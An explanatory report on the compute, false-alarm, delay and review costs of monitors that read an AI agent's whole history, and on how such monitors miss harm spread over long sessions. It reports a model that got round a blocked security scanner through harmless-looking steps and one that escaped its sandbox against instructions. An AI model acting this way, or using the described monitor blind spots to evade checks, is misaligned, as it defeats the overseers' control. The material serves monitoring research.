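# The costs of monitoring an AI agent's whole history: compute, false alarms, delay and human review

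## What a monitor with memory does and where its costs arise

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. On each pass, the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, which is a request for an action such as running a command, opening a file or sending an email. The surrounding software carries out the call and adds the output to the conversation for the model to read on the next pass. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes agents in roughly these terms. A *step* is one action by the agent, usually a tool call, together with its result. A *trajectory* is the sequence of steps in one session, along with the user's messages.

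A *monitor* is a second system that reads what the agent does and flags anything that looks harmful. The simplest monitor looks at one step at a time. It can catch an agent that tries to wipe a company's main database, because that command is alarming regardless of what came before it. It has little basis for judging whether opening a list of customer addresses or emailing an attachment to an outsider is harmful, since agents do both all day for good reasons. But if the attachment is the list, and a web page the agent read ten steps earlier contained an instruction to send it, the steps together amount to theft. A *stateful monitor* can connect these steps because its verdict depends on earlier steps as well as the current one.

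Whether a monitor has memory is separate from how much of the session its verdict covers. A *per-step check* gives a verdict on one step, before or after the agent carries it out, and may or may not read earlier steps as context. A *trajectory-level check* gives a verdict on the whole session or a long stretch of it. A per-step check can run hundreds of times in a session and a trajectory-level check perhaps once, so their costs differ greatly even when both read the same text.

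### Harm that no single step reveals

OpenAI built an internal model to work on its own for very long periods, the same model that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model did things during limited internal use that the company's existing evaluations had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it.

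In one episode, the model was working on a problem when it noticed that other systems had already submitted successful solutions. These were private, and it tried to recover them from the evaluation's backend. A security scanner blocked the attempt, but the model then completed the blocked action through further steps that each looked acceptable on their own. A monitor with access to the history would have seen the blocked attempt and the model's open statements, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was working around the scanner. Because the model was so open, the episode is only weak evidence about agents that hide their intentions, though it is good evidence about controls that judge each action in isolation.

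A monitor also needs the history because an earlier instruction can turn an ordinary step into a violation. In an evaluation based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few training steps as possible, OpenAI had told the same model to post its results only to Slack. The contest's own instructions asked for a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment it ran in, and opened a pull request. A per-step check might well have caught parts of that hour. But opening a pull request is a very ordinary step for a coding agent, and a monitor that no longer had the Slack instruction could not detect that this one broke a rule.

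OpenAI later built a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause the session, but its account doesn't include the monitor's error rates or running cost.

Researchers have also built such trajectories deliberately. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) contains 1,000, in fields such as cybersecurity, politics and daily life, in which early steps that look ethical in isolation prepare for an overtly unethical one. The monitor sees only a part of the trajectory with no open wrongdoing and has to infer how it will end. Pramod and colleagues work with *decomposition attacks*, in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In one of their cases, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, logs in, and emails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt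 the agent before it had done anything wrong, but a flag at message 71 would be too late to prevent the theft.

These collections show that harm *can* escape a monitor that sees only one step at a time, but not how often real harm does so, because the researchers chose the form of the harm in advance. If most real harm is plain from a single step, memory is an expensive way to catch the rest.

### One step on its way through the monitor

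Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day. Each session has 200 steps, and each step adds 500 tokens to the history (a token is a short piece of text, on average somewhat less than an English word). A finished session then contains 100,000 tokens, and each day adds two million steps and a billion tokens of history. Ten of the day's sessions contain real harm, and the company's staff can review 100 cases a day. These numbers are invented, and the sessions are equal in length only to keep the arithmetic simple, since real ones vary enormously.

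Now take step 120 of one session, in which the agent proposes to upload a compressed folder to an outside server.

The monitor first needs an up-to-date *record*, which is the version of the history that it reads. This may be the full text, a window of recent steps, a summary, or a ledger of selected facts, such as which files the agent has opened and which of its requests were refused. Storage costs money, and a summary or ledger also takes work to write. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, describe a bank whose agents sign up new clients. They argue that if the bank logs every model call, reasoning step and tool call, keeping and processing the logs becomes impractical, and that some of the data is held by other companies that don't share it. They give no figure for the logging, so it is unclear how soon it becomes impractical.

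Next, a *filter*, a cheap first check, determines whether the upload gets a more expensive one. Running the filter on one step costs the company little, but it runs two million times a day. If the filter misses a harmful step, the better monitor behind it never checks that step.

If the filter passes the upload on, a language model reads the record and judges the proposed step. When the record is the full text, the model reads 119 finished steps, or 59,500 tokens, to judge one new action. If it does this at every step, the token bill grows faster than the session. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by its *view* (the part of the trajectory it sees), its *cadence* (the points at which it checks) and the function that produces its score. The view and cadence largely determine how much text the company pays to have read. Their own monitors score suspicion from 1 to 10 and average several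 samples, which improves on a single noisy answer but requires generating more answers.

An *alarm rule* then turns the series of scores into one decision about whether to flag the session. Pramod and colleagues use about the simplest possible rule, which flags the session at the first score that reaches a threshold. This takes almost no computation, but the choice of threshold can have serious consequences, because a low one produces false alarms and a high one lets harm pass.

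Whether the upload has to wait depends on the kind of check. A *blocking check* must finish before the step may run, so the agent waits even when the step is harmless. An *after-the-fact check* runs while the agent continues or after it has finished. It causes no delay, but it can come too late to prevent irreversible harm, such as data leaving the company. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that an OpenAI monitor for internal coding agents reviewed interactions within 30 minutes of their completion, and that faster reviews might eventually allow checks before the agent acts.

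Last, if the alarm rule has flagged the session, a person reviews the case. The *audit budget* is the number of cases, or hours of work, that human reviewers can handle in a period, here 100 cases a day. The reviewers may have to be specialists. Srikumar and Nguyen's bank, for example, needs someone who can tell whether an agent that turned a client away made a defensible judgement or a discriminatory one, which takes more than skill at sorting alerts.

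OpenAI runs a pipeline like this on its own models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) lists four automated layers and a human response. The first layer is a set of activation probes, lightweight classifiers that look for patterns in the model's internal activity. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, they are designed to catch as many risks as possible, even if that means some false alarms. OpenAI also sends on a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes do not flag, to find out what they miss. In the second layer, a model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the events from the available transcripts and can run code to examine the evidence. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report, adds that for sensitive work a last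 automated layer compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person. The first stage uses little compute, and the later stages use more.

Much of this checking happens after the agent has acted. Internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, goes directly to the reviewing model without passing through the probes, as do the company's most advanced reinforcement-learning runs (training by trial and reward). For both, NDTV Profit reports, the reviewer checks at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more. In September 2026, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI, as reported by Diario TI, the monitors caught this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. That is fast for a process that includes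 human review, but an agent can take many steps in 18 minutes.

### Rates, and what they are rates of

Suppose the invented company's monitor gives one verdict per session, and a day's verdicts come out like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sessions with real harm | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless sessions | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| All sessions | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all sessions that are harmful, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1 per cent. The *detection rate*, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful sessions that the monitor flags, here 9 of 10. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless sessions that it flags, here 100 of 9,990, or about 1 per cent. *Precision* is the share of flagged sessions that are harmful, here 9 of 109, or about 8 per cent. So a monitor that clears 99 of every 100 harmless sessions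 still sends reviewers about eleven false alarms for each harmful session it catches. The 109 flagged sessions are also nine more than the reviewers have time for.

The low precision comes from the low base rate of harmful sessions. On a test set of 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless sessions, the same monitor would flag 4,500 of the harmful ones and 50 of the harmless ones, for a precision of 99 per cent. Test sets often have a similar balance. In the main set of decomposition attacks that Pramod and colleagues built, 582 of 1,165 trajectories are harmful. They leave out the F1 score, a common summary measure, because it shifts with the share of harmful cases. Instead they report the detection rate that a monitor reaches while it flags fewer than 10 per cent of harmless trajectories. This is a sensible way to compare monitors, but it would not work as an operating setting for the invented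 company, because it allows nearly a thousand false alarms a day and the company has capacity for only 100 reviews.

A real company doesn't know its base rate, either. It has to estimate it from the harm it finds, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. Random checks by people are of limited help. If the invented company's reviewers spent all their time reviewing 100 randomly chosen sessions a day, they would find a harmful one about every ten days.

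All of these rates are per session. Researchers also publish rates per step, and confusing the two can cause an error of a factor of hundreds. A false-positive rate of 1 per cent *per session* gives the company 100 false alarms a day. The same rate *per step*, over two million steps that are nearly all harmless, gives about 20,000, or two in the average session.

For detection, by contrast, a per-step rate can understate how well a monitor catches harmful sessions. If a harmful session contains five harmful steps and the monitor flags one, it has caught the session, but its per-step detection rate is only 20 per cent. If the monitor flags an innocent early step in a session that later turns harmful, the flag counts as a false positive when scored by step and a success when scored by session, although the reviewer who opens the case may find nothing wrong in it yet.

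Pramod and colleagues tested how much that last kind of success inflates a monitor's score. Across 17 configurations, the monitors that judged the agent's actions did well on decomposition attacks, with an area under the curve of 0.95. This measure is the chance that a monitor ranks a random harmful trajectory above a random harmless one, and it ignores where the flag falls. When the researchers gave credit only if the first flag fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the execution of the overall goal, every monitor did poorly.

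## The compute cost of rereading a growing history

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the company has to resend the whole history to the monitor for each check, even though the monitor has just read most of it. The bill depends mainly on how often the monitor reads and how far back it goes each time.

### Five reading schedules

Suppose a session has *n* steps that each add *s* tokens to the history. The formulas below treat the step being judged as complete and leave out the monitor's own instructions, which add a fixed number of tokens to every reading.

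A monitor that reads the session once, at the end, processes *sn* tokens. The invented company's sessions have 200 steps of 500 tokens each, so the monitor processes 100,000 tokens per session.

If each of *n* steps adds *s* tokens, a monitor that rereads the whole history after every step processes *s* tokens the first time, 2*s* the second time and *ns* the last time, for a total of *sn*(*n* + 1)/2. For 200 steps of 500 tokens, that is 10.05 million tokens, about a hundred times as many as reading each step once. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a session of 400 steps requires about four times as many tokens as one of 200.

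The company can make the monitor reread less often. If the monitor reads the full history only after every *k*th step, it makes *n*/*k* readings and processes *sn*(*n* + *k*)/2*k* tokens. With *k* = 10 the total falls to 1.05 million tokens, but the agent can now take nine steps before the monitor reads any of them. The total also still grows quadratically with the number of steps.

A sliding window removes the quadratic growth. The monitor checks every step but reads only the last *w* steps, so the amount it reads per check stops growing once the session is *w* steps long. In the example, a 20-step window uses 1.9 million tokens. The drawback is that an instruction given at the start falls outside the window after 20 steps.

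The last schedule rereads everything at every step but uses *prefix caching*, in which the provider stores its computation for the unchanged beginning of a text and charges less for those tokens. If a cached token costs a fraction *c* of a full-price one, the session costs as much as *sn* + *c* × *sn*(*n* − 1)/2 full-price tokens, or about 1.1 million at *c* = 0.1.

| Schedule | Tokens, or full-price equivalents | Example |
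|---|---|---:|
| One read at the end | *sn* | 100,000 |
| Full reread every *k* = 10 steps | *sn*(*n* + *k*)/2*k* | 1,050,000 |
| Full reread at every step, cached at a tenth | *sn* + 0.1 × *sn*(*n* − 1)/2 | 1,095,000 |
| Window of *w* = 20 steps, at every step | *s*(*nw* − *w*(*w* − 1)/2) | 1,905,000 |
| Full reread at every step | *sn*(*n* + 1)/2 | 10,050,000 |

Real steps differ in length, and under full rereading a long step adds more tokens the earlier it comes. If the agent opens a 10,000-token file at step 10, the monitor reads that file 191 times, for 1.91 million tokens. If the agent opens it at step 190, the file adds only 110,000 tokens. *Context Has a Price* (2026), which studies coding agents, makes the same point about the agent's own prompt. It gives a general formula for the cost, *U* + *cC* + *pO*, where *U*, *C* and *O* are the numbers of uncached input, cached input and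 output tokens, and *c* and *p* are the prices of cached input and output relative to uncached input.

### How caching works and what it costs now

When a model processes a text, it computes numbers for each token, called keys and values, which let it refer back to that token later. According to OpenAI's caching guide, the prompt cache stores these numbers, not the text. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay valid as long as nothing earlier changes. A monitor that adds each new step to the end of its record can therefore reuse nearly all the keys and values from its previous check.

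Cached tokens still commonly cost a tenth of the fresh price, but they cost less on several newer models. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed them at a twentieth of the fresh price on its Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 models, and at a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI charged a twentieth on GPT-6.2 Astra in November, against a tenth on the older GPT-6 Astra. Google charged a tenth on Gemini 3.8 Flash, plus a storage fee of five cents an hour per 100,000 tokens. In June 2026, before the company changed its prices, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed the lowest ratios, from a fiftieth to a hundred-and-twentieth of the fresh price.

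Anthropic and OpenAI also charge more for writing to the cache, usually 1.25 times the fresh price. With that surcharge, full rereading in the example session costs as much as 1.12 million fresh tokens if cache reads are priced at a tenth of the fresh price, about 620,000 at a twentieth and about 370,000 at a fortieth. On Sonnet 5.5, at $2 per million fresh tokens, rereading costs $1.25 a session with caching and $20.10 without.

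The discount lowers the cost of full rereading, but that cost still grows quadratically. If cached tokens are billed at a tenth of the normal price, full rereading becomes more expensive than the uncached 20-step window once a session passes about 370 steps. At a twentieth, this happens at about 740 steps.

Measurements on agents roughly match the arithmetic. In *Parsing the Stream*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) ran an agent on tasks of 120 linked operations and let it reread its full history. The agent made about 142 calls, its history grew to about 33,000 tokens, and its input totaled 2.37 million tokens, close to the 2.36 million given by the formula for a full reread. Each run cost $7.49 without caching, while a conversational version with caching cost about $1.06.

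Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, found that caching saved 41 to 80 per cent across more than 500 web research sessions, using models now about a year old. Most of the saving came from caching a fixed 10,000-token block of instructions at the start, and caching the conversation as well added little. A monitor's prompt usually has short instructions and a long history, so their result is a poor guide to how much a monitor would save.

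### How a monitor loses its cache

Sliding windows work badly with caching. When the window moves forward, the oldest step drops out and the beginning of the text changes, so the stored computation for everything after that point can't be reused. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), which estimates the bills of agents that compress their context, therefore counts every token from a deleted message onward as new input. On Sonnet 5.5, the 20-step window costs $3.81 a session, three times as much as rereading the whole history from the cache.

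A window that moves in jumps avoids most of this. Suppose the monitor lets its record grow to 40 steps, cuts it back to the latest 20, and then lets it grow again. Once the session reaches 20 steps, the monitor always sees at least the last 20, and it needs a fresh start only once every 21 checks. The example session then costs about $0.70 on Sonnet 5.5.

Small edits can be just as expensive. Summarising or truncating earlier text resets the cache from the first changed token. A timestamp at the top of the prompt is worse because it changes with every request. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes a version of this mistake in which the customer pays to write the cache on every request and never reads from it. For the example session, this would cost as much as 12.6 million full-price tokens, a quarter more than with no caching.

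Stored computation also expires. By default, Anthropic deletes it after five minutes without use, while OpenAI's recent models keep it for at least 30 minutes. If the agent waits six minutes for a test suite to finish before step 120, a monitor on Sonnet 5.5 has to process 60,000 tokens again, at about twenty times the cost of a cached check. Anthropic will keep the computation for an hour for a higher fee on writing to the cache. This adds about 12 per cent to the bill for the example session, roughly the same as the extra cost of one such pause.

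Infrequent checks run into this problem more often. On Anthropic's service, they can also miss the cache because the system looks back over at most 20 blocks of text for an earlier entry. A monitor that sends each step as one block and checks every 20 steps will narrowly miss its own previous entry, unless the developer marks a second place to search from.

The agent has usually cached the same history already, but the monitor can rarely reuse that cache. A cache works only with the model that produced it and only for text that matches from the first token, so a monitor that runs on another model or opens with its own instructions must build its own. Anthropic also keeps different organisations' caches separate, so an outside monitoring firm can't use the cache of the company running the agent. That company could run the monitor on the agent's own model and put the monitor's question at the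 very end of the agent's prompt. Reading the history would then take little compute, but the model would be judging its own work.

### Attention and memory

A flat price per token doesn't reflect all of the computation. In a standard language model's attention layers, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so the attention work needed to read a text from scratch grows with the square of its length. If a monitor rereads the whole history from scratch at every step, the total attention work over the session grows with the cube of the number of steps, and doubling the session multiplies it by about eight. With caching, the model compares each new step with the history only once. Apart from the monitor's question and verdict, the whole session then takes about as much attention work as a single read at the end.

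Caching requires the provider to keep the keys and values, which take up far more space than the text. A model with 80 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token would need about 33 gigabytes for a history of 100,000 tokens, while the text itself would take about half a megabyte. This helps explain why caches expire and why Google charges for storage by the hour. A cached price doesn't guarantee that the provider saved any work, since according to OpenAI's guide, the promised cache lifetime covers the price and not the actual reuse of the stored numbers.

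Some providers charge more per token for long prompts. Google doubles the input price of its third-generation Pro model for prompts over 200,000 tokens. Anthropic charges a single rate for most of its current models up to a million tokens, but the price of Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheap model it recommends for classification, rises fivefold when a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, including for cached tokens. A monitor on Haiku 5.5 that rereads everything from the cache at every step costs $0.11 for a 200-step session and about $1.67, fifteen times as much, for a 400-step one.

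### The monitor's bill beside the agent's

The agent also rereads its history, so a monitor that reads everything at every step reads about as much as the agent does. Suppose the invented company's agent runs on Opus 5.5 with working caches and writes 200 of the 500 tokens in each step. Its input costs $2.47 a session and its output $0.80, or $3.27 in total. The table compares this with the cost of several monitors at Anthropic's December prices, excluding the monitors' instructions and verdicts.

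| Monitor | Cost per session | Share of agent's bill |
|---|---:|---:|
| Haiku 5.5, every step, cached | $0.11 | 3% |
| Sonnet 5.5, once at the end | $0.20 | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5, every 10 steps, cached | $0.35 | 11% |
| Sonnet 5.5, every step, cached | $1.25 | 38% |
| Opus 5.5, every step, cached | $2.49 | 76% |
| Sonnet 5.5, 20-step window, every step | $3.81 | 117% |
| Opus 5.5, every step, no caching | $40.20 | 1,230% |

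For 10,000 sessions a day, the agents cost $32,700, and a cached Sonnet check at every step adds about $12,500. Reading each session only once, at the end, adds $2,000, or $1,000 if the company can wait for the results, because Anthropic halves its prices for batch processing.

These shares stay fairly steady as sessions lengthen if the agent and the monitor both keep the full history, but many agents don't. If the agent condenses its earlier work whenever its history reaches 100,000 tokens and the monitor keeps everything, then by step 1,000 the monitor reads 500,000 tokens per check and the agent reads at most 100,000 per step. A monitor on the same model would then use several times as much compute as the agent.

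It is hard to find measurements of how much of a real deployment's compute goes to monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the compute overhead of its constitutional classifiers from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent. However, those classifiers screen a model's outputs for policy violations and do not reread an agent's whole history.

Anthropic has published more detail about how it limits the compute used by one agent monitor. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, *auto mode* replaces the user's approval of each action with a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file reads, searches and edits inside the project skip the classifier. For the remaining actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. If explanations and tool output made up four-fifths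 of each step in the example, omitting them would reduce *s* from 500 tokens to 100 and divide every figure in the schedule table by five. Anthropic omits this text partly for safety, because it could mislead the classifier.

### Reasoning, extra monitors and logs

Caching makes reading cheaper, so the monitor's own output becomes a larger share of the cost. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) explains that output tokens cost the most because a model generates them one at a time. On Sonnet 5.5, one output token costs as much as 100 cached input tokens. If the monitor reasons for 300 tokens before each verdict, it adds $0.60 to the $1.25 cost of reading the example session. At 1,000 tokens per verdict, the reasoning costs $2.00, more than all the reading. Auto mode's classifier therefore first answers with a single token and reasons only about the actions it flags. Both passes use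 the same text up to the last instruction, so the second pass reads almost all of its input from the cache.

Two monitors with different instructions at the top of the prompt cost twice as much as one. Repeated samples from a single monitor, like those that Pramod and colleagues average, can be much cheaper if they are not all sent at once. On Anthropic's service, a cache entry becomes available only once the first response has begun, so five simultaneous readings of a finished 100,000-token session are all billed at full price, for a total of 500,000 tokens. Sending one reading and waiting for its response to begin before sending the other four reduces the total to the equivalent of about 145,000 full-price tokens on Sonnet 5.5.

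Delegating work to subagents can reduce rereading. Four subagents with 50 steps each produce 2.55 million tokens of uncached rereading, compared with 10.05 million for one agent with 200 steps. But each monitor sees only a quarter of the work. Auto mode partly makes up for this by adding a check when an agent delegates a task and another when the result comes back. The second check reviews the subagent's full action history.

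Storing the logs costs a small fraction of what it costs to have a model read them at every step, at least on the figures available. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's twelve real session logs take up 112 megabytes, or about 9 megabytes each, and they chose large ones. At that size the invented company would produce 93 gigabytes a day. OpenAI charges $0.10 per gigabyte per day for searchable file storage, so keeping thirty days of logs would cost about $280 a day. Ordinary software can also process logs quickly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's parser processed 104 megabytes in 0.4 seconds on a single processor core. They warn that budgets based on such logs can be too high, because the format repeats a message's token count on every record that belongs to it. Simply adding up the counts overstated the input by a factor of up to 3.49.

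So storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle to complete logging at Srikumar and Nguyen's bank. They recommend logging less for low-risk agents and point to network security, where operators may record one packet in a thousand. A stateful monitor can't work from a sample of isolated steps, because the missing steps may be the ones that make a later step harmful. The company would have to sample whole sessions instead.

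### Who pays

A company that builds its own monitor on a provider's API pays for every token the monitor uses, so each extra check adds to its bill. Claude Code users once paid for auto mode's checks too. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company stopped charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team users for the classifier's tokens on 7 August 2026 and planned to do the same for Enterprise and API customers within about a month.

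This removes one reason for users to switch the monitor off and gives Anthropic a direct interest in keeping the checks cheap. Anthropic has not published how much it now absorbs, or what share of the agent's bill that cost represents. It describes the overhead only as "a small number of extra tokens per tool call".

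## Long records: what monitors miss and what shorter records lose

A company pays to have its monitor reread the whole history because the monitor might connect a harmful step with something much earlier in the session. In published tests, models often fail to make such connections even when the text they receive contains all the evidence.

### Flagging a session and finding the step

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models audit agents that go wrong without an attacker. Its 596 trajectories average 24 steps. In one, an agent looks up the addresses of several hotels, one lookup fails, and the agent reports a made-up address as confirmed.

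The main test used 536 synthetic trajectories, of which 400 contained at least one risky step. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer versions have since replaced, performed best among 13 general-purpose models. Its published scores imply that it flagged about 88 per cent of the risky trajectories and 24 per cent of the safe ones. It gave the right verdict 85 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for trained human evaluators. That is only about 10 percentage points better than a monitor that called every trajectory risky, which would have been right 75 per cent of the time. None of the six specialised guard models (models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe) reached 75 per cent, though Wang and colleagues ran them with the models' standard prompts, which were not written for this task.

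Models did much worse at finding the risky step. Wang and colleagues scored this with F1, which combines precision and detection rate into one number out of 100. They accepted any answer within three steps of the right one, a generous seven-step window that covers more than a quarter of an average trajectory. Sonnet 4.6 still scored only 59, against 90 for the human evaluators. When it also had to identify which of twelve kinds of failure occurred, it scored 36 and the humans 73. Letting models reason for longer did not reliably help. A flag on a 200-step session is much less useful to a reviewer if the monitor points to the wrong part.

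A full trajectory also includes later steps that may show the damage. To remove this evidence, Wang and colleagues cut each risky trajectory off just after its first risky action and mixed the results with unfinished safe trajectories. Sonnet's detection rate fell to about 40 per cent. Its false-positive rate also fell, to about 6 per cent, so part of the drop in detection may come from a higher threshold for flagging anything. Still, a blocking check also has to decide without seeing later steps, and a company that chose its blocking monitor by its results on finished sessions would greatly overestimate how well it would perform.

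### Harm diluted by harmless text

Trajectories of 24 steps are short. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 guard models on unsafe passages hidden in texts of 250 to 32,000 tokens. The detection rate fell by more than 50 per cent on average between the shortest and longest texts. They also compared harmless padding with repeated copies of the unsafe passage, and concluded that the models fail because the unsafe share of the text shrinks, not because the text is long. In the invented company's sessions, one harmful step of 500 tokens makes up half a per cent of the finished history.

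Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, found something similar with agent histories. They started from a bank-transfer task in SHADE-Arena, a test set in which some agents secretly carry out a harmful side task. They padded the histories with email and file searches until the longest passed 50,000 tokens, and paired each harmful history with a harmless one that differed only in the violation. In one type of violation, the agent pays an email address one letter away from the right one. In another, it splits a large prohibited payment into several small ones.

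The monitor scored each history from 1 to 5 for suspicion. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the average difference in score between harmful and harmless histories shrank to about zero in the group of longest histories. The difference was above 1.5 for most types of violation when one model call extracted the relevant facts and a second call judged only those facts.

That comparison favours the two-step method because Yang and colleagues wrote it a separate extraction prompt for each type of violation but gave the ordinary monitor one general prompt. The general prompt also told the monitor that actions without explicit authorisation are not suspicious. Claude Haiku 4.5 also failed in their test for a reason that has little to do with length. It refused to assess most of the split payments, apparently because it treated the question as a request for help with money laundering.

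Some models lose much more accuracy on long records than others. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent trajectories of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short trajectories did barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-trajectory results gave no sign of this. The average across all seven declined smoothly, but no single monitor followed that pattern. A company therefore has to test its own monitor on sessions as long as the ones it will monitor.

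Dilution can affect activation probes even more severely. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The long test prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens and consisted mostly of ordinary code, but some also contained a harmful request. The table compares several probes with two language models that read the prompts.

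| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, best ten-token stretch | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
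| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The linear probe scores every token and averages the scores, so a harmful request of a few hundred tokens barely changes the result when it sits among 900,000 harmless ones. Using only the highest scores avoids this but can cause false alarms, because among so many tokens some harmless ones nearly always score high. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests averages the scores within each stretch of ten tokens and then takes the highest average. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

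These were single prompts with the harmful request in one place. A probe that searches for the worst ten-token stretch is well suited to finding such a request, but less suited to detecting that two distant steps are dangerous together. On conversations where harmful intent emerged over several turns, the selected probe missed 26 per cent of attacks, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

### Leaving text out on purpose

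Removing some of the text a monitor reads may improve its accuracy as well as lower its cost. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. When Anthropic added the agent's prose and the tool results, the classifier did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less room to present its actions favourably. It does not say how much worse the classifier did, and its published evaluation includes only 52 such actions, so a handful of cases could account for the difference.

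Anthropic also tried removing the user's messages. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

The main loss from stripping out tool results is evidence of where a value came from. If the agent cancels job "abc123", which the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up. Anthropic accepts this because many harmful actions are wrong whatever prompted them. If a file tells the agent to send its environment variables, which often include passwords, to an outside address, the classifier can block the upload without having seen the file. This approach works less well when an action is harmful only because of where a value came from, as when an agent pays a real invoice to an account number taken from a forged email.

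In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. One user, for instance, had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", which doesn't authorise it to overwrite the project's history. A fuller record would not have prevented these misses.

### Windows, summaries and latent states

Other methods shorten the record by position, by rewriting it, or by turning it into numbers.

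| Record | What the monitor reads | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Window | The most recent steps, word for word | Rules and preparations from before the window |
| Running summary | A short text, updated as the session goes on | Early details that seemed unimportant at the time |
| Hierarchical summary | Summaries of blocks of steps, combined at a higher level | Links between minor details in different blocks |
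| Fixed-field ledger | Actions, targets and results entered under set headings | Anything without a heading, such as the tone of a message |
| Latent state | A few vectors computed by a trained model | Exact details, and any chance for a person to read the record |

A monitor can be more accurate with a window of recent steps than with the full history. In *StepShield* (2026), a language model that judged each step with the five preceding steps as context scored 0.59 on a measure of timely detection. With the whole history it scored 0.55 and took 850 milliseconds instead of 510. But the difference is small, and the trajectories had at most 20 steps, so important evidence was rarely far back. In the invented company's session, a 20-step window for the upload at step 120 begins at step 101. If the agent copied the customer list into the folder at step 90, the monitor sees the agent uploading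 the folder to a server but not the earlier copying.

Checking a long text in separate chunks avoids dropping the early part. In Chen and colleagues' tests, this method, with settings adjusted to the length of the text, raised the average result of six guard models by 22 per cent. But if the agent collects the data in one chunk and sends it in another, the monitor never checks both steps together.

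A running summary can in principle carry the customer list from step 90 to step 120, but only if the model writing it identifies the list as important at step 90. In *TRACE*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor called MAGE, which keeps a fixed-size text memory of safety-relevant facts. As the context grew to more than 8,000 words, MAGE's score on a safety benchmark fell from about 78 to 55 per cent. They attribute the drop to MAGE having to choose which facts to keep before their importance is clear. MAGE was a competitor to their own method, which they may have tuned more carefully. Still, the result is discouraging, because 8,000 words is only about a tenth of the invented company's session.

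With hierarchical summaries, one model could summarise a 200-step session in ten blocks of 20 steps, using 500 tokens per block, and a second model could then read 5,000 tokens instead of 100,000. Because each summary covers a complete block, the model writing it can use later steps in that block to interpret earlier ones, but it can't use later blocks. There is little direct evidence on hierarchical summaries. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Kale and colleagues that combining hierarchical and sequential monitoring helps weaker models monitor stronger agents, but this doesn't isolate what the hierarchy contributes or which facts it loses.

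TRACE, Hong and colleagues' own method, uses a latent state. A language model called the *compressor* reads the whole trajectory followed by 16 trained query tokens, and its internal vectors at those 16 positions become the compressed record. A second model, the *reader*, then judges the trajectory with these vectors attached. On the same benchmark as MAGE, TRACE's score fell only from about 79 to 76 per cent.

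TRACE still gives the reader model the full trajectory, because the compressed vectors lose too much detail to use alone. Two models therefore process the text instead of one, so TRACE does not reduce the amount of text to process. It may improve accuracy, however. On three other benchmarks, it was 0.8 to 14.6 percentage points more accurate than the same small models with ordinary fine-tuning.

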